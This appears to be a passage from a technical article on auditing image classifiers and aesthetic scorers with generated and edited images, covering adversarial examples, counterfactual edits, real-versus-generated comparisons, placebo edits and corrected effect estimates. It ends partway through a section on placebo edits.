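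An adversarial example, in the original sense, is a real photograph with a small change that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. The attacker starts from a correctly classified image x and looks for an image x′ with

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x)

where ε is so small that people hardly notice the change. The classifier's gradient shows, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the score of a wrong class. Each pixel changes only slightly, but all the changes push the score in the same direction. One defence, adversarial training, adds such images to the training data with their correct labels. Certified defences come with a proof that no change smaller than a given ε can alter the answer on a certain share of images.

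### Searching a generator

Both defences assume that the attacker starts from a real image. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) drops this assumption. It defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that looks legitimate to people but that the classifier labels differently than they do.

To find new ones, they trained a GAN that draws an image g(z, y) of class y from a latent vector z. Suppose they want a picture of a 3 that the classifier reads as an 8. They start from a random vector z⁰ and adjust z to minimise

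−log f(8 | g(z, 3)) + λ₁ × (1/m) Σᵢ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ × log c(3 | g(z, 3))

The first term rewards a high probability of 8 from the classifier under attack. The second penalises moving any of the m numbers in z by more than ε, because otherwise every search might end at the same picture. The third favours images that c, another classifier trained along with the GAN, still recognises as a 3.

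Since c can also be wrong, Song and colleagues had five workers label each image or reject it as not legitimate, then took the majority answer. On ordinary handwritten digits, this procedure gave the correct label 99.6% of the time.

| Classifier under attack | Success of small changes | Searched images that people labelled as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, first certified defence | At most 35.0% | 86.6% |
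| Digits, second certified defence | At most 5.8% | 88.8% |
| Digits, adversarial training | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| House numbers, adversarial training | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Gender of faces, adversarial training | 20.5% | 91.1% |

In the last column, the 88.8% for the second certified classifier is the share of generated images in which people still saw the intended digit. For the digit 1, the share was only 57.3%. These figures are not error rates, because every image counted had already fooled the classifier; the search was designed to produce only such images. The images also did not look perfect. When people saw one next to a real digit, they picked out the generated one 77% to 78% of the time.

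Song and colleagues then tested other classifiers on the images that had fooled one adversarially trained classifier and that people had labelled with the intended class. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Classifier | Real digits | Searched images | Searched images with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one under attack | 98.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Same architecture, ordinary training | 99.5 | 95.1 | 78.3 |
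| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3 | 92.7 | 73.8 |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4 | 93.7 | 84.9 |
| First certified defence | 95.8 | 77.1 | 78.1 |
| Second certified defence | 98.2 | 84.3 | 63.0 |

The other classifiers got most of the searched images right, so the images did not share a flaw that makes every network misclassify them. Still, the ordinary ResNet's error rate was about ten times as high on these images as on real digits (7.3% against 0.7%). The images may have been unusual digits, or the generator may have drawn them badly, and accuracy alone cannot show which. In the last column, the search could also add a faint pattern to the pixels, which is a second kind of attack.

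Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, changed the generator instead of the latent vector. They continued a GAN's training with an extra reward for images that the classifier got wrong. People gave the intended label to 80% of the digits that fooled a certified classifier. Drawing latent vectors at random does not protect against such a generator, because its weights have already been tuned to fool the classifier. Even after 30 rounds of training the classifier on the images that fooled it, a newly tuned generator could still produce others that did.

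Training a generator to fool a classifier conflicted with training it to produce realistic images. When Dunn and colleagues tuned a generator of ImageNet pictures towards particular wrong classes, its image quality score typically fell from 70 to 12. They had people check the labels only for digits, so some of the ImageNet pictures may no longer have shown the intended object.

In *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020) searched a GAN that generates company logos for ones that a detector would detect as traffic signs. The search succeeded in 67% and 76% of attempts on two detectors and in 5% on a third. Between 17% and 64% of the logos also fooled a detector they were not made for.

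The first logos looked artificial because the search had pushed the latent vector z far from the values seen in training. A penalty that kept the mean of the numbers in z near 0 and their variance near 1 solved this. A latent vector can therefore look like an ordinary random draw and still be the result of a search.

### How rare the failures might be

These experiments show that a generator can produce images on which people and a classifier disagree. This is unsurprising by itself, since the definition also covers any real photograph that a classifier gets wrong. The adversarially trained digit classifier already misclassified 1.6% of real digits. The relevant measures for an audit are how often the classifier misclassifies random samples and how much higher that rate is than it would be for true images.

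Suppose 1 latent vector in 10,000 produces an image that fools the classifier. If the classifier's outputs lie between 0 and 1, these images can shift the mean output by at most 0.0001 and an estimated effect by at most 0.0002. A random sample of 692 images would contain none of them about 93% of the time. An attacker could still find a thousand such vectors and report each one as a failure.

Song and colleagues use an approximation to explain why their search succeeds, and the approximation also shows why random draws behave differently. Suppose z has 100 numbers, and the raw score of the wrong class rises or falls by 1 for each unit of change in any of them. An attacker who moves every number by 0.1 in the direction that raises the score increases it by 100 × 0.1 = 10, enough to take a probability from 0.01 to 0.995. If the same 100 steps raise or lower the score at random, they mostly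 cancel, and the score typically changes by √100 × 0.1 = 1. The probability then moves to about 0.03 or 0.004, with equal likelihood.

None of this proves that failures are rare. A search would succeed just as well if 10% of latent vectors fooled the classifier, and the mean could then be off by 0.1. In the most relevant comparison, Dunn and colleagues sampled a GAN that they had not tuned against the classifier. Its images fooled the certified classifier far less often than the tuned GAN's did. People gave the intended label to only 66% of the images that fooled it, so about a third of the classifier's apparent mistakes occurred because the generator hadn't produced the intended class.

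An auditor can estimate the classifier's error rate by having people label random images. If the people check 3,000 images and never disagree with the classifier, the true rate is probably below 0.1% (the upper end of a 95% interval). But that result would not rule out a response gap. If generated images lowered every output from 0.95 to 0.85, the classifier would still label all of them correctly, but its mean output would be 0.10 too low.

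### Edits that follow the audited classifier's gradient

The experiments above used GANs and date from 2018 to 2020. Much the same search now runs on diffusion models in visual counterfactual explanations, which look for a small, realistic change that flips a classifier's decision. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, write the usual objective as

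λ × (distance of f(x′) from the desired answer) + D(x′, x)

where D measures how far the edited image x′ is from the original x. An adversarial example can satisfy this objective very well. Oueslati and colleagues warn that the search can collapse into an attack, which changes the decision with a faint pattern and leaves everything a person could name as it was.

The newer methods try to prevent this in different ways. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) start from an adversarial attack. At each step, they follow the classifier's gradient towards the desired class and use a diffusion model to remove meaningless noise from the image before the classifier scores it. They also penalise changes to spurious factors, which are properties that correlate with the label without determining it. Finally, they restore the original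 pixels outside the region that needed to change.

That penalty may suit an explanation, but it can make an audit fail. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may rely on the spurious factors that their method holds fixed. For example, they consider changing a traffic sign's content more informative than changing its shape. An auditor checking whether the classifier has learned the shape as a shortcut needs to change the shape and keep the content.

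*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed amount of noise to the image and repeatedly adjusts the noisy version. The classifier's gradient determines the direction of each change and where changes may appear. Penalties keep the result similar to the original, and the process stops once the classifier's probability for the desired class reaches a threshold.

The stopping rule makes the change in output useless for estimating how much the edited property affects the classifier. Suppose the originals average 0.15 and the threshold is 0.90. Every successful edit then ends at 0.90 or slightly above, so the average change is at least 0.75 however much the classifier depends on that property. The size of the edit may still be informative, because a classifier that barely uses a property should need a larger change to it.

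Oueslati and colleagues edit images without a separate classifier. They build a layer of named concepts into the diffusion model, and a user steers the edit by switching a concept on or off. This is closer to an audit, because an auditor can set the concept first and run the classifier only on the finished image, without the classifier's gradient influencing that image.

Edits guided by the classifier can still give an auditor ideas about what to test. If many of them darken the skin around the eyes, she can define that as an attribute, change it without using the classifier, and measure the effect on a fresh random sample. It also matters that she discards failed edits without using the classifier. If she uses it to decide which edits succeeded, she has searched for images that move its score, even though no gradient was involved.

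### Striking examples, prompts and attributes

Choosing examples after seeing the scores is also a search. In the earlier calculation with matched pairs, the differences in output had a variance of 0.018, or a standard deviation of about 0.134. If the true average effect is zero and the differences are normally distributed, the ten largest increases among 1,000 pairs will average about 0.35. A figure showing those ten pairs would suggest a strong effect, even though every image was drawn at random.

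Another kind of search chooses which attributes to generate. In *Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models*, McDuff, Ma and colleagues (2019) tested commercial face analysis systems with a GAN that draws faces of a requested race and gender. They used Bayesian optimisation to choose each new test based on earlier results, and found almost 50% more failures than with random sampling. The search also favoured combinations unlike those it had already found, because otherwise it might have kept testing similar combinations. They compare their approach to finding adversarial examples.

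Such a search distorts the overall error rate more than the rate within each group. Suppose a system fails on 20% of faces in one group and 4% in another. If the groups are equally common, the overall rate is 12%. If a search draws 80% of its images from the first group, the failure rate among those it draws is 16.8%. As with uneven filtering, weighting the groups equally corrects this, unless the search also favored some images over others within a group.

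Text-to-image models allow many more combinations of attributes. In *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024) tested a dog classifier on 1,032 combinations of weather, location, time of day, colour and viewpoint. They generated 50 images for each combination with Stable Diffusion 2.1. Accuracy was 0.98 for white dogs seen from the side on a sunny beach and 0.66 for blue dogs seen from behind in foggy mountains at night. Their search found all of the least accurate 10% of combinations after testing 30% to 40% of the full set. The average accuracy over the tested combinations was at first lower than the average over the full set, and reached it only as the search tested the remaining combinations.

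Even that final figure weights blue and brown dogs equally, so it does not describe any real population of dogs. A search for low accuracy can also turn up prompts where the generator fails, not the classifier. When Le Coz and colleagues asked for a green dog in the mountains on a rainy night, nearly all the images looked like cartoons. Replacing "raining" with "snowing" fixed the problem.

Chance also lowers the worst scores. If the classifier's true accuracy were 0.90 for all 1,032 combinations, and each were tested on 50 images, the lowest score would still be about 0.74. Testing the worst combinations on new images would show which are really difficult.

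### Patterns that people do not see

A classifier may respond differently to generated images than to real ones even when the images are sampled at random, without an adversarial search, because it can use patterns that people do not notice. Oueslati and colleagues call the patterns that adversarial attacks exploit non-robust features. Some of them carry real information about the label. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered training photographs so that a classifier assigned them to wrong classes, then relabelled them with those classes. Almost every label looked wrong to a person, yet a new network trained only on these images classified ordinary test photographs far better than chance.

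A generator may leave out faint patterns that affect a classifier, and people looking at its images wouldn't notice. Suppose reflections in the lenses leave a faint texture in 80% of real images with eyeglasses, and other causes produce the same texture in 10% of those without. If the texture raises a classifier's output by 0.2, it contributes 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.14 to the true effect of eyeglasses. A generator that never produces the texture misses this entire contribution, even if its frames look realistic. So does one that adds the texture to half of all its images regardless of eyeglasses. These generators would avoid the error only if the texture were equally common in real images with and without eyeglasses.

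Ordinary classifiers seem to benefit from such patterns. Oueslati and colleagues note that classifiers trained to resist attacks produce more meaningful counterfactual edits but are often significantly less accurate. This fits the idea that classifiers give up some useful information to resist attacks, although the training could also reduce accuracy in other ways. The predictor that rejected accurate simulated brain scans may also have relied on such patterns.

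Purification defences regenerate every input before the classifier receives it, for example by adding noise and then removing it with a diffusion model. Qiao and colleagues use the same operation to clean up their edits. Purification can erase an attacker's pattern without changing the classifier, but it can also erase faint patterns that were in the original photograph.

Purifying a photograph that nobody has attacked is in effect a null edit. It usually lowers a classifier's accuracy somewhat, which shows that regeneration alone can change the classifier's answers. If accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, at least 5% of the answers changed from right to wrong, but more may have changed, since 8% becoming wrong and 3% becoming right would produce the same drop. Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in probability that leave the answer the same.

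Regenerating only part of an image preserves more of the original, but the choice of region matters. Zeng and colleagues regenerate only the pixels inside a mask, which they place where the classifier's gradient is largest, so they replace the pixels to which the classifier is most sensitive. A null edit of the same region would show how much of the change in output comes from regeneration alone.

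## The same model on real and generated images

Researchers can test whether a classifier treats generated images like real ones by running it on both and comparing its accuracy, the particular mistakes it makes, or the effect of changing an attribute. Auditors need to know whether the effect is the same on both kinds of image. Accuracy is easier to compare because it requires only labelled images of both kinds, whereas comparing effects requires a way to change the attribute in real photographs too.

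### Accuracy

In *GenSyn10*, Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026) built a generated counterpart to CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. They wrote prompts for the same ten classes, produced 60,000 images with FLUX.2, HunyuanImage 3.0 and Qwen-Image, and shrank them to 32 × 32 pixels. They then tested 17 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 on 10,000 generated images each, and all 17 did worse than on photographs. The table shows the percentage accuracy of six of them before and after further training on generated images.

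| Classifier | Photographs, before | Generated, before | Photographs, after | Generated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base | 98.83 | 96.86 | 94.50 | 99.79 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 98.47 | 96.71 | 92.60 | 99.88 |
| ViT-Base/16 | 94.97 | 92.77 | 95.12 | 99.85 |
| MobileNetV2 | 94.05 | 84.99 | 73.40 | 98.92 |
| ResNet-50 | 93.66 | 84.73 | 52.02 | 98.73 |
| MNASNet-1.0 | 81.67 | 74.32 | 67.19 | 92.20 |

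Before the extra training, the best classifier lost only two percentage points of accuracy, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.17% to 3.14%. The ranking of the 17 classifiers hardly changed (rank correlation 0.95), so someone who only wanted to know which classifier was best could have used the generated images.

The size of the drop varied considerably between classifiers, so a gap measured on one is a poor guide to the gap for another. ViT-Base/16 and MobileNetV2 are less than a point apart on photographs but almost eight points apart on generated images. The seven classifiers that came already trained for CIFAR-10 lost 7.4 to 9.1 points, while nine of the ten first trained on ImageNet lost only 1.8 to 4.3. Training on a larger collection may make a classifier less sensitive to the differences between real and generated images, but the two groups also differ in architecture.

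Khan and colleagues also retrained the same architectures to tell generated images from photographs. Swin-Base did this with 99.94% accuracy, which puts the total variation distance between the two sets above 0.99. That distance would allow almost any drop in classification accuracy, but the Swin-Base trained to recognise the ten classes lost only two points. This is a practical example of a classifier whose accuracy is mostly unaffected by differences that a detector can find.

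Some of the drop may have causes other than the way the generators draw. A fifth of the prompts asked for difficult pictures, for example with the object partly hidden, slightly blurred or cropped at the edge of the frame. The generators also sometimes drew the wrong object, as when HunyuanImage drew bulls instead of bullfrogs. Khan and colleagues looked through the images and replaced the errors they found, but they may have missed others.

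With simpler prompts, a classifier can do better on generated images than on real ones. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, used Google's Imagen to generate images from prompts such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", then tested an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on them. The classifier failed on 0.11% of generated Persian cats, 0.48% of flies and 0.93% of crayfish. On ImageNet's test photographs of the same animals, it failed on 16%, 8% and 18%. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the generated images show more typical examples of each animal than the photographs do.

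The results after further training also suggest that generated classes are easy to separate. All 17 classifiers became more accurate on generated images than they had ever been on photographs. Repetition may explain part of this. Khan and colleagues made the 60,000 images from only 10,000 prompts, so many test images probably share a prompt with a training image. But ResNet-50's accuracy on photographs fell to 52% as its accuracy on generated images rose to almost 99%. It had evidently learned cues that distinguish generated frogs from generated ships but are much less useful for real ones.

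A small drop in accuracy on generated images can still cause a large error in an audit. Suppose a tenth of the images show snow, and all of Swin-Base's extra errors occur on those images. Its accuracy on snowy scenes would then fall by almost 20 points, and an auditor would overstate by that much how harmful snow is. A larger drop could be harmless if it were the same with and without snow.

### Mistakes found with generated images

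Wiles and colleagues looked for descriptions of images on which a classifier fails. They generated images of a class and had a captioning model describe the ones the classifier got wrong. They then added these descriptions to the prompt and measured the error rate on new images. With the plain prompt for flies, ResNet-50 classified 0.0014% of the images as bees. Adding "it is on a flower" raised this to 0.72%. For crayfish, adding "it is in a net" raised the share classified as a chain-link fence from 0.00047% to 1.73%.

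The generator could have caused some of this increase. Wiles and colleagues report that it drew the wrong object 1.45% of the time even for unambiguous prompts, about twice as often as the classifier mistook flies on flowers for bees. If mentioning a flower led the generator to draw a bee instead of a fly in one image out of 200, the classifier would label those images correctly, but its labels would still count as errors.

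A test on real photographs avoids this problem. Wiles and colleagues searched Google Images for "fly", "fly on flower", "crayfish" and "crayfish in net", and for each search collected 30 pictures that showed the right animal. The classifier labelled two of the 30 flies on flowers as bees, compared with none from the plain "fly" search. It labelled four of the 30 crayfish in nets as chain-link fences, compared with none from the plain "crayfish" search. These numbers are too small to provide strong evidence. If two mistakes fell at random among the 60 fly pictures, both would be in the flower group about a quarter of the time. Four mistakes among the 60 crayfish pictures would all be in the net group about 6% of the time.

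They also ran a larger test with 36 other pairs of a true class and a mistaken one. For each description, they downloaded 100 pictures from Google and ran five versions of ResNet-50 on them. Six of the 36 mistakes appeared in these pictures, and all six became more frequent with the added description. For four of these mistakes, the table shows the percentages of Google pictures and generated images that the classifier assigned to the wrong class, without and with the description.

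| Class and added description | Mistaken for | Generated | Change | Real | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, flying | Hummingbird | 0.003 → 7.35 | +7.3 | 1.10 → 10.31 | +9.2 |
| Chameleon, orange and white, holding a stick | Agama (another lizard) | 0.15 → 1.01 | +0.9 | 1.70 → 4.35 | +2.7 |
| Lighthouse, on a small island at the horizon | Submarine | 0.04 → 12.50 | +12.5 | 0.38 → 2.68 | +2.3 |
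| Lighter, with a flame | Candle | 5.37 → 41.67 | +36.3 | 0.65 → 2.63 | +2.0 |

The change went in the same direction for real and generated images in all four cases, but its size differed. The increase for chameleons was about a third as large on generated images as on real ones, while the increase for lighters was 18 times as large. Some of this difference may come from using one network for the generated images and the average of five for the real ones. Ratios are even less reliable than differences. Flying made the hummingbird mistake about nine times as common among real robins but more than 2,000 times as common among generated ones, mainly because the classifier almost never made it on the plain prompt.

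The other 30 mistakes did not occur on the real pictures, with or without the description. Wiles and colleagues presume that they had too few pictures to observe them. That could be true of mistakes that affect less than 1% of images, but it cannot explain the absence of the most frequent ones. On generated images, the classifier mistook 75% of white envelopes with a red dot for ping-pong balls, and 42% of white, fluffy feather boas for Maltese dogs. At rates close to those, 100 pictures would have been enough to observe the mistakes. Either these mistakes are much rarer on real photographs, or the search returned few pictures that matched the description.

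Even if these error rates matched perfectly, that would not show that an attribute has the same *effect* in real images as in generated ones. Adding "flying" to a prompt or a search also changes the background, the camera angle and how large the bird appears. Imagen can also misrepresent how common an attribute is. Wiles and colleagues found blue crayfish in 9 of 100 generated images, although only about 1 real crayfish in 10,000 is blue. A mistake on a generated image is a good reason to look for the same mistake in photographs, but how often it occurs has to be measured on photographs.

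### Skin colour in portraits and generated faces

Balakrishnan and colleagues ran the same two gender classifiers on portraits of politicians and on generated faces. In both sets, the classifiers made more errors on women than on men. They made the most errors on dark-skinned women in the portraits, but skin tone had no consistent effect on their errors on generated faces. Balakrishnan and colleagues also fitted a regression to the generated faces to estimate the effects of several attributes at once. Facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age all had significant effects on the error rate, while the effect of skin tone was negligible.

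They attribute the disagreement to confounding in the portraits, where hair length correlates with both gender and skin colour. This is plausible, but the evidence that short hair causes errors comes from the generated faces. If the classifiers respond differently to generated and real hair, hair length may explain less of the pattern in the portraits than it seems to.

The disagreement could also come from flaws in the generated faces. When Balakrishnan and colleagues turned dark-skinned men into women, the generator tended to add earrings. A classifier that uses earrings as a sign of gender would do better on these dark-skinned women, the group with the most errors in the portraits. The regression cannot correct for this because the annotators did not record earrings. The generator also tended to add beards when it lengthened men's hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues consider this a likely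 reason longer hair did not raise the error rate for men, so one of the "no effect" results on generated faces may be an artefact.

The two comparisons may also measure the effects of different attributes. Scandinavian and African politicians differ in facial features as well as skin colour, whereas each set of matched generated faces is meant to keep the features roughly the same. If a classifier makes more errors on faces with certain features, its error rates on the portraits will differ between the groups even when skin colour has no effect.

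Confounding makes the portraits unreliable as evidence about skin colour, but that doesn't mean the generated faces give the right answer. A better test would be to recolour the skin in the portraits and run the same two classifiers on them. If darker skin raised the error rate on women in the edited portraits but not in generated faces, the generated faces would be misleading.

Some tests with generated faces do show differences between racial groups. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* reports a test of three models that judge whether two pictures show the same person. The researchers generated 100 sets of six faces, covering two genders and three racial groups, and varied each face's pose, lighting, age and expression, which gave 10,200 images and 48,000 pairs. Generated faces don't depict real people, so nine annotators judged each pair, and the researchers used a trimmed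 average of their answers as the truth. All three models had their lowest error rates on White faces, and one did particularly badly on Black women when the pose changed.

Here too, part of the difference could come from the generator. If it produces Black faces with less variety than White ones, different people will look more alike, and a recognition model will confuse them more often. The human labels make this somewhat less likely, since annotators judged pairs about equally consistently across the groups, but a model may still respond to similarities that people overlook. The study did not include the same models' results on comparable photographs, so it does not show how far the differences carry over to real images.

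### The same edit on photographs and generated faces

*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) directly compares the same models on real and generated images, though it tests scorers instead of classifiers. A scorer gives each image a number for how good it looks. Developers use scorers to select training images for text-to-image models and to choose among a model's outputs. An auditor can measure an attribute's effect on a score just as she would on a classifier's output.

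Xu changed skin lightness in 210 real faces from FairFace, a collection of photographs labelled by race, gender and age, and in 54 faces generated with SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion. The edit raised or lowered the lightness of the skin pixels by 5, 10 or 15 units, with soft edges, and left the rest of the image unchanged. The edit used no generative model, so only the starting images differed between the two sets.

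For every face, Xu subtracted the original's score from each edited version's score and summarised the results in two numbers. The asymmetry is positive if lightened versions tend to score higher than darkened ones, and negative if the reverse is true. The fidelity index is positive if the score tends to fall whether the skin is lightened or darkened.

Xu also simulated how developers use scorers, by choosing the highest-scoring of four candidates and measuring how much lighter or darker the skin was than with a random choice. The differences are given in individual typology angle, a dermatological measure of skin colour on which lower values mean darker skin. Asterisks in the table mark results that are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

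| Scorer | Asymmetry, generated | Asymmetry, real | Shift in chosen skin tone, generated | Shift in chosen skin tone, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | −0.211* | +0.032* | −26.1°* | +0.2° |
| PickScore | −0.051 | −0.008 | −5.2°* | −3.2°* |
| HPSv2 | −0.0027* | +0.0022* | −14.3°* | +4.3°* |
| ImageReward | +0.014 | +0.016 | −0.2° | −1.3° |

LAION-Aesthetics gave generated faces a higher score when Xu darkened their skin and a lower one when he lightened it. With real faces, the score fell in both cases, slightly more for darkening. An auditor who had only the generated faces would have concluded that LAION-Aesthetics scores darker skin much higher, and that choosing the highest-scoring of four images would darken the result by about one level on the six-level scale dermatologists use. On real faces, lighter skin scored higher than darker skin, but by a much smaller margin,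 and the shift in the chosen skin tone was indistinguishable from zero.

The other scorers did not all behave this way. Xu compared generated and real faces on the fidelity index, the asymmetry and the shift for each of the four scorers, making 12 comparisons. In four, the results for generated and real faces were both significant but had opposite signs. These were the asymmetry of LAION-Aesthetics and all three HPSv2 measures, although two of the HPSv2 results involved changes in score that Xu considers negligible. In two comparisons, both from PickScore, the effect had the same sign in both sets but was smaller for real faces. In the remaining six, at least one of the two results was not clearly different from zero.

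The HPSv2 results also show that a tiny effect on the score can matter. Choosing the best of four images depends only on the order of their scores, so a difference of a few thousandths can change which image is chosen. This selection shifted the chosen skin tone by 14.3° towards darker skin on generated faces and by 4.3° towards lighter skin on real faces.

### Placebo edits

LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore gave real faces lower scores whether the skin was made lighter or darker, so Xu suspected that the editing, not the skin colour, was lowering the scores. He made three placebo edits to the same 210 photographs. One applied the same change in lightness to everything except the skin, another shifted all the colours, and the last blurred the whole image.

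Changing the background lowered the scores about as much as changing the skin did. The ratio of the two penalties was 0.81 for LAION-Aesthetics (95% interval 0.54 to 1.19) and 1.22 for PickScore (0.91 to 1.62). The penalty therefore does not seem to be specific to skin. Xu calls it a preference for fidelity, meaning the scorer rates the unaltered picture higher.

That description fits only one scorer well. LAION-Aesthetics penalised all four kinds of edit, and penalised blur about six times as much as a change in skin tone. PickScore gave higher scores to strongly blurred photographs, ImageReward clearly penalised only blur, and HPSv2 penalised none of the edits. An auditor who used only blur as a placebo would have reached different conclusions about different scorers. It therefore helps to choose a placebo that resembles the real edit as closely as possible.

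Xu made the placebo edits only to photographs, however, so they cannot explain the result of −0.211 on generated faces. He attributes this result to SDXL changing lighting and composition along with skin tone. But each comparison is between two versions of one image with the same composition, so differences between SDXL's images can matter only if they change how the scorer responds to the edit. For example, if the generated faces are too bright, darkening them may simply improve the exposure.

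Lighting could plausibly explain the apparent preference for darker skin. Xu cites an audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues, who chose not to measure skin tone because estimates of it were highly sensitive to lighting and shading in generated images. Darkening the background of the 54 generated faces would test this explanation. If that also raised the score, the apparent preference would be due to the overall darkness of the image.

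### How much the reversal proves

The generated faces come from three scenes, three random seeds and six skin tones, which gives 54 combinations, while the photographs show 210 people in far more varied settings. Real portraits taken in the same three scenes might also have given a different result from FairFace. The edit also had a somewhat larger effect on the generated faces, where one unit of lightness changed the measured skin tone by 3.35°, compared with 2.05° on real ones. This difference alone would not reverse the direction of an effect.

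The 54 generated faces are also not independent, because six of them share each combination of scene and seed. Xu's 95% interval for the asymmetry, −0.269 to −0.153, assumes independence. In the worst case, where six faces carry no more information than one, the interval would be about 2.4 times as wide, roughly −0.35 to −0.07, and would still exclude both zero and the value for real faces. The reversal for LAION-Aesthetics is therefore unlikely to be due to sampling error, but it may be specific to these three scenes.

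Xu's paper is a preprint about four scorers, and three of the four use related networks. Classifiers might be less sensitive to such differences, since developers train them to recognise what is in a picture, not to judge how good it looks. But the effect changed with the starting images even though the edit was exact in both sets, so better editing cannot remove this risk. Dec-CaCE compares two generated images, so it is exposed to the risk even if the generator changes the attribute perfectly. Comparing an edited photograph with a null edit of the same photograph reduces the risk, as long as both stay close to the original.

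### Which attributes allow an exact comparison

Xu proposes three conditions for auditing an attribute by editing the pixels of an existing image:

- **The rest of the picture can stay the same**, including the pose and the background.
- **The edit is reversible and leaves few artefacts**, so that the model does not react to traces of the editing.
- **The attribute can be measured on a continuous scale**, and the measurement follows the edit.

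Skin lightness meets all three. In 98% of cases, the measured skin tone moved in the same direction as the edit, and no pixels reached the limits of the colour range.

Body width meets none of them. Xu stretched and squeezed the torsos of people in 54 generated images, and three of the four scorers clearly preferred the original. Xu concludes that the scorers were reacting to the distortion rather than preferring average bodies, because scores fell as the distortion increased (a correlation of −0.40) but had almost no correlation with measured body width (+0.004). The evidence against an effect of width is weaker than these correlations suggest. The width measurement hardly registered the stretching, so a scorer could have a real preference about body width and still show no correlation with it.

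Photographs of people with naturally different builds avoid the distortion but bring back the confounding. In a trial with pictures of 62 athletes, two scorers' ratings varied with body shape, but the relationship was no longer significant after Xu accounted for height, sex and sport, partly because weightlifters are built differently from other athletes.

The conditions also limit what an auditor can learn about generators from this kind of comparison. She can recolour skin in a real image or draw a marker on a real mammogram, and compare the effect with that in generated images. But she cannot exactly edit a patient's sex or age in a real image, so she cannot check the generator this way for those attributes.

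## Correcting the estimate and reporting it

An auditor can correct some of her generator's errors and bound the size of others. The remedies range from comparing a different set of images to photographing people again, and each relies on an assumption that she should state in her report.

An example audit with invented numbers shows how they are used together. A classifier estimates whether a person is over 40, and the auditor wants to know how eyeglasses affect its output. She has 2,000 photographs that represent the population, half of which show people wearing eyeglasses. She runs each photograph through an editor twice, once requesting eyeglasses and once requesting none, so one edit in each pair is a null edit. The table gives the classifier's mean output.

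| Photographs | Original | Generated with eyeglasses | Generated without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with eyeglasses | 0.70 | 0.62 (null edit) | 0.33 |
| 1,000 without | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.37 (null edit) |
| All 2,000 | | 0.60 | 0.35 |

### Putting both versions through the generator

The first remedy is to compare generated images only with each other, which gives an effect of 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25. Comparing each original with its edited version would give 0.37 for people with eyeglasses and 0.18 for people without.

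The estimate of 0.25 is right only if the two response gaps are equal, and the null edits show that they are not. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* justifies the generated baseline by noting that the reconstruction and the counterfactual share a latent vector, but this does not make the gaps equal.

### Subtracting the gap measured by null edits

The null edits in the table give these response gaps:

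with eyeglasses: 0.62 − 0.70 = −0.08

without eyeglasses: 0.37 − 0.40 = −0.03

Subtracting these gaps from the generated means gives 0.68 with eyeglasses and 0.38 without, so the corrected effect is 0.30.

The two groups of original photographs also differ by 0.30, but this is a coincidence. According to the corrected numbers, people who wear eyeglasses would score 0.36 without them, while the other group scores 0.40, so the groups differ in other ways. Eyeglasses have a larger effect on the people who wear them (0.34 against 0.26), and the two differences cancel in this example.

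The correction adds uncertainty because the gaps come from a sample too. Suppose the auditor measures them on 250 other photographs of each kind, and the change caused by a null edit has a standard deviation of 0.15. If the differences between the 2,000 generated pairs have a standard deviation of 0.134, as in the earlier example, the variance of the corrected effect is

0.134² / 2,000 + 0.15² / 250 + 0.15² / 250 ≈ 0.00019

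The 95% interval is 0.273 to 0.327. Without the correction it would be 0.244 to 0.256, which is much narrower but excludes 0.30. Nearly all of the variance comes from the 500 real photographs, so generating more pairs would hardly narrow the interval. If the auditor measures the gaps on the same 2,000 photographs, the errors are no longer independent, but she can bootstrap whole photographs and recompute the correction each time.

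### If edited images have a different gap

The correction assumes that an edited image has the same gap as a null edit with the same attribute value. The auditor cannot test this assumption without true counterfactuals, and it could easily fail. For example, a null edit redraws eyeglasses already in the photograph, while a real edit has to create them. Some editors return every null edit unchanged by design, so the measured gap is zero even if their real edits are poor.

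She can still calculate how much an error would matter. Let d₁ be the extra gap on images to which the editor added eyeglasses, and d₀ the extra gap on images from which it removed them. Half of the images under each intervention are null edits, so the corrected effect becomes

0.30 − (d₁ − d₀) / 2

An error of 0.05 in only one gap moves the effect to 0.275 or 0.325. Errors of 0.05 in opposite directions move it to 0.25 or 0.35, and equal errors cancel. If she had generated all the images from random noise, none would be null edits, so the errors would count in full and the effect could lie anywhere from 0.20 to 0.40.

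Allowing for both sampling error and errors of up to 0.05 in each gap, the range for the worked audit is about 0.22 to 0.38. For the estimate of 0.30 to fall to zero, d₁ and d₀ would have to differ by 0.60. For a corrected effect of 0.04, a difference of 0.08 would be enough. Reporting the difference that would bring the estimate to zero lets readers judge the result even if they disagree with the auditor about how large the errors might be.

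### Placebo edits of similar size

Placebo edits help decide whether 0.05 is a reasonable limit. In the worked audit, the editor could replace eyeglasses with a similar pair, and redraw the skin around the eyes of people without eyeglasses.

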